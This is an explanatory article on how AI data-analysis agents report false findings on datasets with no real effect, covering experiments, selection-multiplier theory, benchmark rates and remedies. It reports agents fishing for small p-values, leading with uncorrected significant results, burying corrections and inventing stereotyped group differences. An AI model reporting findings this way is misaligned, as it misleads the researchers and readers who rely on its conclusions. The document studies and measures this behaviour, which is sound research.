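# False Findings by AI Data-Analysis Agents When the Data Contain No Signal

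## What a false positive is when an AI agent analyses data

A data-analysis agent is a language model that inspects a dataset, writes and runs statistical code, and reports a conclusion with little or no human direction. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used systems that can do this. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites a survey from February and March 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of the economists among them, regularly used such tools. An agent produces a false positive when it reports an effect or association that does not exist. In ordinary research nobody knows the true answer, so the error usually goes unnoticed. To measure such errors, researchers give agents data known to lack the effect.

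In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski simulated 100 people with 5 demographic characteristics and 6 behavioural indicators, all random noise, and asked Claude Code whether the data held any interesting patterns. A few minutes later, Claude reported that people with more education took part in fewer leisure activities each month (a rank correlation of −0.23, p = 0.019), and that people with no formal education reported nearly 2.5 times as many activities as people with undergraduate degrees (p = 0.007). It also drew a graph and attributed a slight rise in activities among postgraduates to more flexible schedules at that stage of a career.

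Kucharski then asked whether the analysis was robust, given how many comparisons Claude had made. Claude reversed itself and correctly concluded that no finding in the dataset held up. It now counted about 25 tests and, after correcting for them, gave a p-value of 0.475. It also conceded that it had picked the two most extreme education groups after seeing the pattern.

He opened a fresh session on the same data and got three new findings. Women reported twice as many leisure activities as men (12.4 a month against 5.8, p = 0.0001). More screen time was associated with fewer daily steps among the young and more among the over-70s. Professionals who spent longer on screens walked more, while unemployed people who did so walked less. For each finding, Claude wrote a paragraph on why it mattered, with advice for survey designers and public health campaigns.

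### From prompt to report

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program, called a harness, executes the commands the model writes and returns the results, which the model uses to choose its next step. In the workflow that Gunsilius and colleagues describe, a researcher puts data files in a folder, perhaps with a codebook, and types a request. The request may specify an exact statistical design or be as open as "find me something interesting". The agent inspects the files, writes code, runs preliminary analyses, revises them and chooses an estimate to report. One pass from the prompt to the final answer is called a run. The model keeps no memory between runs unless the harness stores notes for it, and it generates text partly at random, so two runs on identical data can report different estimates.

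An agent has many choices to make even when the request is precise. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) specified the dataset, the hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate. In one task, this quantity was the difference in the probability of a red card between dark-skinned and light-skinned footballers. The agents still chose how to clean the data, how to handle missing values, which control variables to include and which model to fit. Each returned its code, a written report, a p-value and a statement of whether the analysis supported the hypothesis. Kucharski's prompt left all of these analysis choices to Claude, as well as the choice of hypothesis.

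### p-values, errors and the number of tests

The null hypothesis is normally that an effect is exactly zero, for instance that education has no relation to leisure activities. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines the p-value as the probability that the test statistic would have been at least as large as the one observed if every assumption behind the test, including the null hypothesis, were correct. Claude's p = 0.019 therefore means that if education and leisure were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would turn up in 1.9% of samples. It does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 1.9% chance of being true. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, finds that this misreading is common even among people with advanced statistical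 training.

One assumption that Greenland and colleagues list is that nobody used intermediate results to decide which analyses to present. Claude violated this assumption in the first session by looking at many comparisons and presenting the strongest.

When the null hypothesis is true and all the other assumptions hold, the p-value is uniform between 0 and 1, so it is as likely to fall between 0.60 and 0.65 as between 0 and 0.05. The significance level is a cut-off, conventionally 0.05, that the researcher fixes before seeing the data. A researcher who runs one planned test and reports a finding whenever p is at or below 0.05 will be wrong on 5% of the datasets that contain no effect. This share is the false-positive rate. The opposite error is to miss a real effect. The detection rate, which statisticians call power, is the share of datasets with a real effect on which the analyst reports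 one. Both rates are needed to judge an agent, because an agent that never reported an effect would have a false-positive rate of zero but also a detection rate of zero.

Kucharski's dataset has 30 pairings of a demographic variable with a behavioural one (5 × 6). If an agent tests each pairing at the 5% level, the expected number of false positives is 30 × 0.05 = 1.5. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 30 are non-significant is 0.95^30, or about 0.21, which leaves a 79% chance of at least one false positive. Independence is a fair approximation for columns of unrelated noise. In real data the outcomes tend to be correlated, which usually lowers the chance of at least one false positive, though the expected number stays at 1.5.

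An agent might also try more than thirty comparisons. The second session's findings about screen time compare how two behaviours are related in different demographic groups. Six behaviours make 15 pairs, and comparing each pair under 5 ways of grouping people adds 75 comparisons, before the agent changes any definitions or drops any outliers.

A multiple-testing correction sets a stricter threshold to allow for the number of tests. Bonferroni's method divides the significance level by that number or, equivalently, multiplies each p-value by it, as Claude did (0.019 × 25 = 0.475). Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with the Bonferroni threshold, the next smallest with a slightly looser one, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. Both methods keep the chance of any false positive among the counted tests at or below 5%, and Holm's detects at least as many real effects.

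A Bonferroni correction is reliable only if the p-values and the number of tests are correct. Kucharski's second session gave p = 0.0001 for the difference between women and men. Correcting for 30 tests would raise that to only 0.003, and it would take more than 500 tests to raise it above 0.05. Yet the first session, which according to its own output had covered all pairwise correlations and group comparisons in the same data, gave p = 0.019 as the strongest result. Kucharski does not explain the mismatch. The two sessions may have used different tests, or one of them may have reported a wrong number.

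### Three ways to make data with nothing in them

Experimenters measure an agent's false positive rate by building many null datasets, meaning datasets in which they know the effect in question is absent. A single dataset can show that an agent is capable of a false positive, but not how often it produces them. Even an analyst who runs one planned test at the 5% significance level will report an effect in about one null dataset in twenty.

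Experimenters can simulate the data outright. Gunsilius and colleagues generated an imaginary trial of an employment programme in which the variable for participation enters none of the equations that produce the outcomes, so every effect of the programme is zero. Simulation also lets experimenters add an effect of known size later and measure the detection rate on otherwise identical data. But Gunsilius and colleagues point out that stylised data might provoke behaviour that real data would not. Simulated data can also contain unintended patterns. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, built some artificial stock-return series by resampling from a finite pool of historical values. Some of the agents' models matched repeated sequences in the series and used them to forecast the next return. Liu took the main error rates from series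 with freshly drawn random shocks instead.

Another method, used by Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, is to shuffle each column of a real dataset independently. Every column keeps its name and exact values, but a row no longer describes a real person or case, and any relation between columns is due to chance. Any association an agent then reports is false. The shuffled data are less realistic, because shuffling also destroys ordinary relations among background variables, such as the one between age and income, and an attentive agent could notice this.

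A placebo treatment disturbs the data less, because the experimenter changes only the label that marks who received the treatment, either reassigning it at random or inventing one for an intervention that never took place. Gunsilius and colleagues did both with data from published economics experiments. Outcomes and background variables keep their real relations to one another, and only the treatment effect is sure to be zero. Scoring must therefore be limited to claims about that effect, since an agent that reported a link between, say, age and health might well be right.

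All three methods remove the effect from the process that generates the data, but any particular sample can still contain chance patterns. A false positive normally consists of such patterns.

### Scoring the p-value or the verdict

An experimenter who uses null datasets must define what counts as a reported finding. Gunsilius and colleagues use the p-value, counting a false positive when the analysis the agent chose to report has p ≤ 0.05. The natural baseline is about 5%, the rate expected from an agent that did not let the results guide its choice of analysis.

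The alternative is to score the agent's verdict, its final yes-or-no conclusion, regardless of the p-values it computed along the way. Liu asks agents whether their forecasting model will beat a simple historical average and counts each "yes" on null data as a false positive. Most users act on the verdict, but it has no 5% benchmark because, unless told otherwise, the agent decides how much evidence is enough. Liu calls the verdict "a test of unknown size and power", where "size" means the false-positive rate. For comparison, Liu runs a conventional regression test with Holm's correction on the same samples. Rewolinski and colleagues ask for a graded verdict from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes) and compare an agent's answers on the real data with its answers on the shuffled version.

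The two scores can disagree about the same run. Claude's first answer to Kucharski is a false positive on both. After his question, the verdict was correct, but the report still included the raw p-value of 0.019, which the p-value score would count as a false positive. In the second session, Claude reported the two findings about screen time with correlations but no p-values, so a p-value score would have missed them. Both findings were also weak. The correlation between screen time and steps was −0.26 among 18–30-year-olds. If the four age groups were about equal in size, each had about 25 people, and in a group that small, chance alone gives a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in five.

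Some false findings involve no test at all. Kucharski, in *Real signals or artificial stereotypes?*, labelled 2,000 simulated survey responses "UK", pasted in exact copies labelled "US", and asked Microsoft's Copilot how the two countries differed. Copilot described differences in tone, intensity and wording. When he gave it identical statements about career aspirations for five countries, its own keyword count was the same for each, but it still reported that Italians were three times as likely as Britons to want a career in the arts. Chance cannot explain these differences, because the responses were identical across groups. Kucharski attributes them to the model's stereotypes of each nationality. He used Copilot's default mode, and notes that some "thinking" models do spot the duplication, typically by running code to count the responses. Only a score based on the agent's verdict would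 catch this kind of error.

### The human precedent

Statisticians had already worked out most of the problem for human analysts. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used real participants and standard methods to produce the false finding that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made people nearly a year and a half younger than listening to a control song did (p = 0.040). They used data from 20 undergraduates and adjusted for the age of each participant's father. They also had considerable freedom over what to measure and report, which they call researcher degrees of freedom.

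Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn measured how much flexibility in analysis raises the false-positive rate. For each of several choices open to an analyst, they simulated 15,000 samples of pure noise and counted how often at least one available analysis reached p < 0.05. Being able to choose between two correlated outcomes and their average raised the rate from 5% to 9.5%. The rate was 7.7% when the analyst could add ten observations per group if the first test failed, 11.7% when gender could be used as a control or in an interaction, and 12.6% when one of three experimental conditions could be dropped. With all four combined, it was 60.7%. That is within the range of 54% to 98% that Gunsilius and colleagues measured for four AI agents asked for a compelling finding on simulated null data.

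Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that a p-value can be invalid even when a researcher runs only one sensible test and hides no failures, if different data would have led to a different sensible test. Their example is a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better or worse on a mathematics problem depending on whether it is about health care or the military. An effect among men only would fit the theory, because men might be more ideological, but so would an effect among women only, because women might be more sensitive to context. The researcher sees one of these patterns, tests it once, and honestly reports having done one test.

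*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents, as do Bertran and colleagues. With human researchers, the argument always relied on a guess about what they would have done with different data, and Gelman and Loken admit that this can seem unfair to the people they criticise. With an agent, researchers can check this directly. Gunsilius and colleagues rerun the same agent with the same prompt on resampled versions of the data. From its choices they estimate a selection multiplier, which is how much more likely the agent is to choose an analysis when that analysis gives a favourable p-value than it is overall.

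## Why choosing a test after seeing the data breaks its error rate

When an agent chooses its test after inspecting the data, its false-positive rate is no longer guaranteed to be 5%. Gunsilius and colleagues derive how much this changes the error rate. Their theory applies to the p-value an agent reports, not to the conclusion it draws.

### The agent as a random map

In their model, an agent is a random map from a dataset to an analysis:

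Q = A(D, Ξ)

D is the dataset, and Q is the analysis the agent reports. Ξ is the randomness in the model's text and in the programs it runs. The map A includes the language model, its tools, the prompt and any supporting files, which all stay the same from run to run.

An "analysis" here is a statistical model together with a null hypothesis. Restricting the sample to women, dropping outliers or redefining the outcome produces a different analysis. Each analysis q has its own program, which can compute a p-value for any dataset, including those for which the agent would have chosen a different analysis.

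The p-value of a fixed analysis q is valid if, when the null hypothesis is true, Pr(p ≤ α) ≤ α for every significance level α. This probability is an average over all the datasets that might have arisen. But an agent that chooses its analysis Q after seeing the data reports the p-value of q only for datasets that lead it to choose q. A reader of the report therefore needs Pr(p ≤ α | Q = q) ≤ α, which the guarantee for a fixed analysis does not imply.

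Suppose a researcher asks how a minimum-wage increase affected employment, and the agent looks at both teenagers and adults. Either test would be valid if the researcher had named it in advance. But if the agent reports whichever group shows the larger response, it will tend to report on teenagers when chance has produced a large difference among them. Small p-values will then be more common in its reports on teenagers than if it had reported the teenage result for every dataset.

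### Deriving the selection multiplier

Let H(u) be the probability that the p-value of q is at or below u, given that the null hypothesis is true and the agent chose q. By Bayes' rule,

H(u) = Pr(p ≤ u) × Pr(Q = q | p ≤ u) / Pr(Q = q)

If the test is exactly calibrated, Pr(p ≤ u) is simply u. The remaining ratio is the selection multiplier, λ(u). It compares how often the agent chooses q when q's p-value is at or below u with how often it chooses q overall. So

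H(u) = u × λ(u)

The corrected p-value is the share of the agent's reports of this analysis on null data that would have a p-value at least as small as the one reported. If an agent reports p = 0.03 and the multiplier at that value is 2, that share is 6% and the corrected p-value is 0.06. When the choice is unrelated to the p-value, the multiplier is 1 and no correction is needed. A multiplier below 1 means the agent tends to avoid the analysis when it looks favourable, and the corrected p-value is lower than the reported one.

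The multiplier depends on only two selection probabilities. Suppose an agent chooses an analysis on 40% of the null datasets where its p-value is at or below 0.05, and on 10% of the others. It then chooses the analysis 11.5% of the time overall (0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 10%), so the multiplier is 40/11.5, or about 3.5, and the false-positive rate given selection is about 17%. Gunsilius and colleagues can therefore estimate the multiplier by replay, without knowing what else the agent tried or why it chose the analysis.

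### Two worked examples

Take an agent that must choose between two analyses and picks the first with probability 1 − p, where p is the first analysis's own p-value. It picks that analysis 98% of the time when p = 0.02 and 10% of the time when p = 0.9. Because p is uniform when the null hypothesis is true, the agent picks the analysis half the time overall. When p is at or below u, it picks it with average probability 1 − u/2. The multiplier is therefore (1 − u/2) / (1/2) = 2 − u, and

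H(u) = 2u − u²

At u = 0.05 this is 0.0975, so a nominal 5% test rejects 9.75% of the time, even though the agent's preference is mild and the test itself is exact. Restoring a 5% rate would require rejecting only when the reported p-value is about 0.025 or less.

This example is a special case of a result that Sood (2024) proved for any known selection rule in *Selective inference is easier with p-values*. Suppose an analyst who sees p = x uses the p-value with probability s(x). The corrected p-value is then the area under s between 0 and p, divided by the total area between 0 and 1. Setting s(x) = 1 − x gives 2p − p² again. If a researcher publishes only when p ≤ 0.05, every published result is significant, so the error rate given publication is 100% when the null hypothesis is true. Sood shows that the correction is valid for most p-values in common use, including those from regression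 F-tests and permutation tests. However, it requires knowing the selection rule, and nobody knows the rule an AI agent follows.

The other example from Gunsilius and colleagues has six independent outcomes, none with a real effect. The selector reports the smallest of the six p-values 80% of the time and one at random otherwise. The smallest is at or below u unless all six are above it, which gives

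H(u) = 0.2u + 0.8 × [1 − (1 − u)^6]

At u = 0.05 the term in square brackets is 0.265, so H(0.05) is about 0.22 and the multiplier is about 4.4. A reported p-value of 0.01 becomes 0.049, just below the 0.05 threshold. A selector that always took the smallest p-value would have a false-positive rate of 26.5%, so choosing at random a fifth of the time lowers the rate only to about 22%.

### Why counting the tests is not enough

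In this example, a Bonferroni correction would multiply the p-value by 6, more than the 4.4 needed to correct for the selection. Gunsilius and colleagues prove that if an agent chooses among K analyses whose null hypotheses are all true, the average multiplier, weighted by how often the agent reports each analysis, is at most K. The multiplier for any single analysis can be much larger.

Suppose an agent reports analysis A unless an independent analysis B has p ≤ 0.01, in which case it reports B. With Bonferroni's correction for two tests, the agent's overall false-positive rate on null data is about 3.5%, which is acceptable. Yet every report of B on null data is a significant false finding, because Bonferroni only doubles B's p-value, leaving it at or below 0.02. The conditional correction would multiply it by 100. Bonferroni therefore controls the agent's overall error rate here, but not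 the error rate among reports of B. The conditional correction gives the stricter guarantee, since a procedure that is valid for each analysis the agent might report is also valid on average.

Bonferroni's overall guarantee also requires a list of analyses fixed before anyone sees the data, and the list must include every analysis the agent would have reported on any dataset. An agent that corrects its own work normally counts only the tests it happened to run, as Claude did for Kucharski. Gunsilius and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol for the most statistically compelling effect of New Jersey's 1992 minimum-wage increase on employment in fast-food restaurants. The agent counted 26 specifications and applied Holm's method, which raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. When they ran it again on subsamples of the restaurants, its count ranged from 6 to 194, and at least a quarter of the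 runs reported an analysis that was not among the original 26. The original list was therefore too short for Holm's guarantee to apply, even though correcting for it had already left a borderline result far from significant. There were 129 distinct analyses in all, and correcting for even 38 would raise the p-value to 1. Correcting with the estimated multiplier instead gave 0.053.

### Honest agents and correct code

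The derivation does not depend on the agent's motives, so the multiplier can rise above 1 even when the agent is not deliberately hunting for significance. Gelman and Loken make a similar argument about human researchers.

In one of their applications, Gunsilius and colleagues gave GPT-6-Luna, another OpenAI model, survey data from 46 countries. They asked it to brief a pro-immigration group on whether immigration is associated with lower support for the welfare state, and to lead with the most compelling finding. The agent ran the same regression on six outcomes, and in its log it called the additional regressions a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision to stop or change the model". It then led with support for the unemployed because that outcome had "the clearest negative estimate". The agent followed the prompt and tried to limit its search. The estimated multiplier of 2.42 raised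 the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030, but the finding remained significant, so selection does not by itself make a result false.

Checking the code does not reveal the problem either, because the error can come from the agent's choice of which test to report, even when each test is sound. Gunsilius and colleagues took analysis programs that GPT-6-Luna had written for simulated trials and ran them unchanged on new datasets that contained no effect. The programs rejected the null hypothesis on 4.1% to 5.9% of these datasets, close to the intended 5%. When the same model could choose its analysis after seeing each null dataset, it reported p ≤ 0.05 on 97 of 99.

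A methodological review can miss this for the same reason. In the minimum-wage application, GPT-6.1-Sol reviewed 2,983 analyses by GPT-6-Luna and judged 98.5% of them free of major errors. That rose to 99.5% after Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 audited the reviews. The reviewer saw each final script and its stated hypothesis, with the estimates and p-values removed. But GPT-6-Luna had chosen each employment measure at least twice as often when it gave the most significant result among the main alternatives as when it didn't, and one measure 12.6 times as often. Every option was defensible, so a reviewer looking at one script had no reason to object. The multiplier depends on what the agent would have written for other datasets, which a single script doesn't show.

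### What the theory assumes

The formula H(u) = u × λ(u) follows from Bayes' rule and the assumption that the test is calibrated, without any assumption about how the agent behaves. If the code is wrong, the faulty test's own rejection rate replaces u as the first factor, so the inflation from the faulty code multiplies the inflation from choosing the test after seeing the data. A test that rejects 10% of the time instead of 5%, combined with a multiplier of 4, gives a false-positive rate of 40%. Under the heading "Trust your agent", Gunsilius and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that the code is correct and that the agent describes its own analysis accurately.

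They also assume that the user wrote the prompt without looking at the data. A user who reads a disappointing answer and asks for another look adds human selection that the multiplier does not include. Their analysis also excludes the case where the agent, after settling on a model and hypothesis, tries different ways of computing the p-value, such as different standard errors, and picks a favorable one. They leave that extension to later work.

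Estimating the multiplier requires two more assumptions. The agent must be similarly selective on smaller samples, and it must choose the analysis often enough for it to recur in replays. Gunsilius and colleagues acknowledge that a request such as "find me something interesting" may violate the second assumption. Kucharski's two sessions, which produced entirely different findings from the same data, suggest the concern is realistic. The formula still holds then, but λ may be impossible to estimate in practice.

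### Phantom evidence

*Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) treats selection as one of three ways that generative AI produces convincing false results. It measures the evidence in a convincing result by its likelihood ratio, the probability of getting such a result if the claim is true divided by the probability if the claim is false. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the claim is true after seeing the result are the prior odds times this ratio.

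The likelihood ratio for a data-analysis agent's positive finding is its detection rate divided by its false-positive rate. A planned test with an 80% detection rate and a 5% false-positive rate has a ratio of 16, so a positive result turns odds of 1 to 4 that an effect is real into odds of 4 to 1. An agent that detects every real effect but also reports one on 98% of null datasets has a ratio of 1.02, so its findings barely change the odds.

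The denominator, which Kamitani and Shirakawa regard as the decisive part, is the chance baseline. One thing that raises it is generation: a model trained to produce plausible output can produce it whether or not the claim is true. Selection raises it further when someone tries many analyses and reports the best. Leakage occurs when information about the right answer enters the analysis by a side route, for example when a researcher uses the evaluation data to choose predictors. Kamitani and Shirakawa combine the three in one formula:

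chance baseline ≈ 1 − (1 − g)^m, with g = (1 − ℓ)γ + ℓr

Here γ is the chance that one attempt looks convincing through generation alone, m is the effective number of independent attempts, ℓ is the degree of leakage, and r is the chance that a leaked attempt succeeds when the claim is false. The paper's own symbol for leakage is λ, which is unrelated to the selection multiplier. In the paper's running example, γ is 2%, m is 20 and there is no leakage. The baseline rises from 2% to 33%, and with a 90% detection rate the likelihood ratio falls from 45 to 2.7. If a tenth of the attempts also leaked, and leaked attempts succeeded 90% of the time, the baseline would be 90% and the ratio would be 1.

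The formula follows from elementary probability if the attempts are independent and one success is enough for a report. Without leakage, it reduces to the calculation that gave 79% for thirty independent tests on Kucharski's data. But an agent's attempts are rarely independent. Twenty regressions that differ only in their control variables might be equivalent to two or three independent tests. Agents also do not always report the best result, and in the six-outcome example the formula would give 26.5% instead of the correct 22%. Kamitani and Shirakawa concede that m has no unique value unless someone can list every analysis that might have been tried, and they offer the formula to show how errors enter, not to estimate their size. The selection multiplier does not require counting attempts, but it covers only selection.

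The largest source of phantom evidence in their running example does not carry over to p-values. Phantom evidence is the gap between the evidence an observer perceives and the evidence that exists, and in the example it totals 18.3 bits. Generation accounts for 14.3 of these, because the observer assumes the generator would produce something convincing one time in a million, when it would do so one time in fifty. A person looking at a photorealistic image may make this mistake. But someone who reads p = 0.05 assumes a chance of one in twenty, which is correct for a single planned test. That leaves only selection and leakage to explain false positives scored on p-values. Generation matters more for conclusions reached without a statistical test, such as the national differences that Copilot described in identical survey responses.

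Kamitani and Shirakawa's case study is the reconstruction of images from the brain activity of people who looked at them. In their hypothetical example, a genuine reconstruction looks realistic 95% of the time and a spurious one 90% of the time, so realism has a likelihood ratio of only 1.06. Testing whether the reconstruction identifies the true image among 100 candidates could raise the ratio to 90. They also cite a reanalysis by their own group that measured the effect of leakage. Reconstructions that differed substantially from the originals still scored about 75% on a two-way identification test, where chance is 50%, because the test used the same image features that had guided the reconstruction. Neither example involves data-analysis agents, so applying them to agents relies on the logic being the same.

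It is a theorem that, once the data have been recorded, no rewriting or polishing can add information about whether the effect is real. Claude's explanation that postgraduates have flexible schedules therefore added nothing to the evidence in Kucharski's data. The theorem assumes that no outside information enters, and a language model does have information from its training. That information might make a claim more credible, but the support would come from earlier research, not from the dataset. The authors also describe phantom evidence as fading exponentially after publication, but they label this an assumption.

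### Whether a permutation test is enough

Kamitani and Shirakawa consider the objection that competent analysts measure the chance baseline instead of assuming it. In a permutation test, the analyst shuffles the treatment labels many times, recomputes the result each time, and counts how often the shuffled data give a result at least as strong as the real data. They accept that this is good practice and describe their argument as a generalisation of it. They reply that a control must cover the whole process, including the rule for selecting what to report.

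Permutation tests, as analysts usually run them, do not correct for choosing a test after seeing the data. Suppose an agent tries twenty outcomes, picks the best, and then shuffles the labels a thousand times while recomputing only that outcome. The resulting p-value would be accurate if the analysis had been fixed in advance, but it needs the same correction for selection as any other p-value. If the agent instead searches all twenty outcomes again on every shuffled dataset, the comparison includes the search. Kamitani and Shirakawa blur this distinction when they object that a null distribution built inside the same pipeline shares its selection rule. If the rule runs again on each shuffled dataset, the test accounts for it.

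A permutation test can control the error rate if it repeats the agent's whole run each time the treatment labels are shuffled. Reaching p = 0.05 takes at least 19 extra runs. Shuffling the labels removes the treatment's effect on every outcome at once, so a significant result is evidence that the treatment affects something, but not necessarily the outcome the agent reported.

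## Simulated experiments with no effect to find

Gunsilius and colleagues simulated a trial of an employment-support programme that has no effect, and included many variables for an agent to search. The trial has 2,000 people at four sites, and a random half of the people at each site take part in the programme. The data include each person's age, sex, parenthood, education, household size, employment, earnings and months out of work at the start. They also include nine outcomes, measured after 6 months and again after 12: employment, weekly hours, monthly earnings, financial security, food insecurity, debt in collections, psychological distress, self-rated health and enrolment in training.

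Two hidden traits, both fairly stable over time, drive most of the outcomes. One depends on education, age and the local labour market, and the other is correlated with the first. People who score high on both tend to have jobs, better health and more secure finances, so the outcomes correlate much as they would in a real survey. Participation in the programme does not affect any of these outcomes.

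A codebook prescribed a least-squares regression of an outcome on participation and site, with robust standard errors and a two-sided test. The agent could choose the outcome, the follow-up date, the group of participants and any baseline characteristics to control for. The prompt said the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding to motivate its next study" and invited the agent to compare outcomes, dates and groups. It also told the agent to explain its choice and discuss the finding's exploratory nature.

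Nine outcomes at two dates make 18 possible tests on the full sample. If these tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value at or below 0.05 would be 60%. Splitting the sample by sex, parenthood, previous employment, site and education adds 14 subgroups, which brings the total to 270 tests before the agent varies any control variables.

### What the agents reported

OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna analysed 100 of these datasets once each. Its code failed on one, and it led with a finding that had p ≤ 0.05 on 97 of the other 99 (98%). The rate was 88% for GPT-6.1-Sol, 74% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 54% for Claude Opus 5.5. Within each company, the stronger model had the lower rate.

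The false findings came from GPT-6-Luna's choice of analysis, not from errors in its code, since its programs for these trials had error rates close to 5% on fresh null data. Gunsilius and colleagues also reran the model on random subsamples of 200 people. It chose its original analysis again on 10.1% of the subsamples where that analysis gave a p-value at least as small as the original one, but on only 0.3% of the others. The p-value therefore strongly influenced which analysis the model reported.

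The 98% rate applies to data with no effect to find, so it does not mean that 98% of the model's findings are false. In another version of the trial, the programme raised employment after 12 months by 6.2 percentage points, with knock-on effects on hours, earnings and training. GPT-6-Luna again reported a significant result on all 99 usable datasets, but only 12 of its lead results were for an outcome that the programme did not affect. When the effect on employment was 9.6 points, only 1 of 99 was. An agent that looks for small p-values will usually report a real effect if the data contain a large enough one.

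### The agents' own corrections

Many of the reports on null data included a correction for multiple testing, although the prompt had not asked for one. Gunsilius and colleagues used GPT-6.1-Sol to classify the content of the reports, including whether the first 800 characters gave any concrete reason to doubt the finding. Calling the finding exploratory did not count as a reason. All columns after the first describe only the reports that led with p ≤ 0.05.

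| Agent | Reports leading with p ≤ 0.05 | Tests the agent said it ran (median) | Applied a correction | Gave the corrected p-value in the opening | Gave no concrete reason for doubt in the opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 97 of 99 | 90 | 58% | 7% | 85% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88 of 100 | 312 | 100% | 25% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74 of 100 | 342 | 100% | 7% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 of 97 | 378 | 96% | 10% | 35% |

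Claude Opus 5.5 reported the most tests and had the lowest false-positive rate, so the amount of searching does not explain the differences between models. It was more likely than the others to lead with a result that was not significant.

Three of the four agents corrected nearly all of their significant findings for multiple testing somewhere in the report. A Bonferroni correction for 312 tests is strict, requiring a p-value below 0.00016. But the prompt asked for a single finding, and the agents never returned the corrected p-value for it. Among the Claude models, about 65% of Sonnet's significant reports and 54% of Opus's opened with a statement that the finding failed, for example because it did not survive correction or was consistent with chance. The figures were 18% for GPT-6.1-Sol and 1% for GPT-6-Luna.

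Even a prominent correction would not guarantee a 5% error rate, because the agent's list of tests depends on the data. Suppose an agent tests the 18 outcomes on the full sample and stops if any result is significant after a Bonferroni correction for 18 tests. Otherwise, it also tests each outcome in each of the 14 subgroups and corrects for all 270 tests. Each correction is right for the number of tests run so far, but the agent has two chances to report a false finding, each with a probability of nearly 5%. If the tests are independent, its overall error rate is about 9%.

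The error is larger when an agent compares results without formally testing them. An agent might print a table of average outcomes, notice the three largest of the 18 differences and test only those. It would then correct for three tests, although it had in effect made 18 comparisons. If the outcomes were independent, its false-positive rate would be about 26%.

Gunsilius and colleagues shuffled the state labels in the data from the minimum-wage application and ran GPT-6.1-Sol 200 times. Its test counts, which had already varied widely with the original labels, ranged from 12 to 1,252. Multiplying a p-value of 0.0005 by the number of tests would give 0.006 at the smallest count and 0.63 at the largest.

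These corrections can also discard real effects. Gunsilius and colleagues examined 49 simulated trials with a moderate effect on employment, and GPT-6.1-Sol reported the same analysis in all 49. The prompt asked for a compelling finding but did not direct the agent to search. In 40 runs the agent corrected for 18 tests, and in the other 9 it made no correction. After the agent's own corrections, the effect remained significant in 30 of the 49 trials.

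For comparison, the researchers ranked each p-value among those from 51 runs on null data in which the agent had reported the same analysis. This method, which corrects for how the agent chooses, kept 39 of the 49 effects, including all 30 that the agent's own corrections had kept. The nine extra effects had uncorrected p-values between 0.003 and 0.02. In three runs, the agent kept findings with p-values in that range only because it had not corrected them. Similar evidence therefore led to different conclusions depending on whether the agent made a correction.

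### Ten rounds of search on one outcome

The error rate is much lower when the agent has less to choose from. In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) fixed the outcome and the study population, and let agents choose only how to adjust for each unit's history. They took real records from four databases covering Formula 1 drivers, classified advertisements, books sold on Amazon and users of a beer-review site. They then randomly assigned each unit to treatment or control to simulate an experiment in which the treatment had no effect on the outcome.

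Some users of a beer-review site post far more ratings than others, so adjusting for each user's earlier activity makes a comparison of treated and untreated users more precise. The agent wrote small programs that computed measures of this activity, such as the number of ratings in the previous 90 days. A fixed statistical procedure then used these measures to estimate the treatment effect. Because treatment is assigned at random, any program chosen in advance gives an unbiased estimate.

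Each agent had ten rounds and proposed one program per round. After each round, it saw the estimate, 95% confidence interval and p-value for every program it had tried. According to the prompt, the product team believed the treatment worked and wanted to know whether the experiment showed a significant effect. In the last round, the agent chose which program's result to report. He et al. counted a false positive whenever the reported interval excluded zero, which is equivalent to a p-value below 0.05.

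Eleven language models each analyzed 240 simulated experiments with no effect to find. When the agents could see the complete data throughout, the false-positive rate was 11.1% overall and ranged from 9.6% to 12.5% across models. With 240 experiments per model, chance alone could produce that much variation, so there is little sign that the choice of model mattered.

He and colleagues describe this as double the expected 5%, but search accounts for only part of the excess. Each model's first program, proposed before it saw any results, already had a false-positive rate of 7.5%, and searching raised that rate by about half. The initial rate may have been high because of an unlucky set of random assignments. All methods shared the same assignments in the main part of the study. If the eleven models also shared assignments here, one unlucky set would have raised all their rates.

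A larger check supports this explanation. He and his colleagues took programs from two of the models and drew 2,000 new random assignments for each, this time with a real effect of known size. When they fixed each analysis before seeing the data it would be used on, the 95% intervals missed the true effect 5.0% and 5.1% of the time, very close to the intended 5%. When they reported whichever of ten programs most strongly rejected the true value, the intervals missed it 7.5% and 8.0% of the time. In both experiments, searching added about three or four percentage points.

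### Locking the analysis before the data arrive

The remedy that He and colleagues propose is a timing rule called Lock Before Reveal. It lets an agent learn from the results without choosing an analysis on the same data that it uses as evidence. The experiment arrives in ten batches, and each round has three steps:

1. The agent submits a program, and the system fits its prediction models on data from earlier batches and from before the experiment. Both are then locked.
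2. The system reveals the next batch and analyses it with the locked program. Nobody can revise that result later.
3. The agent sees the results so far and may use them to design the program for the following batch.

The final estimate averages the results from all ten batches, so it uses all the data. In the zero-effect experiments, the rule lowered the false-positive rate to between 5.4% and 7.9%, or 6.8% overall. The overall rate is about the same as the 7.5% for the first programs, which involved no search.

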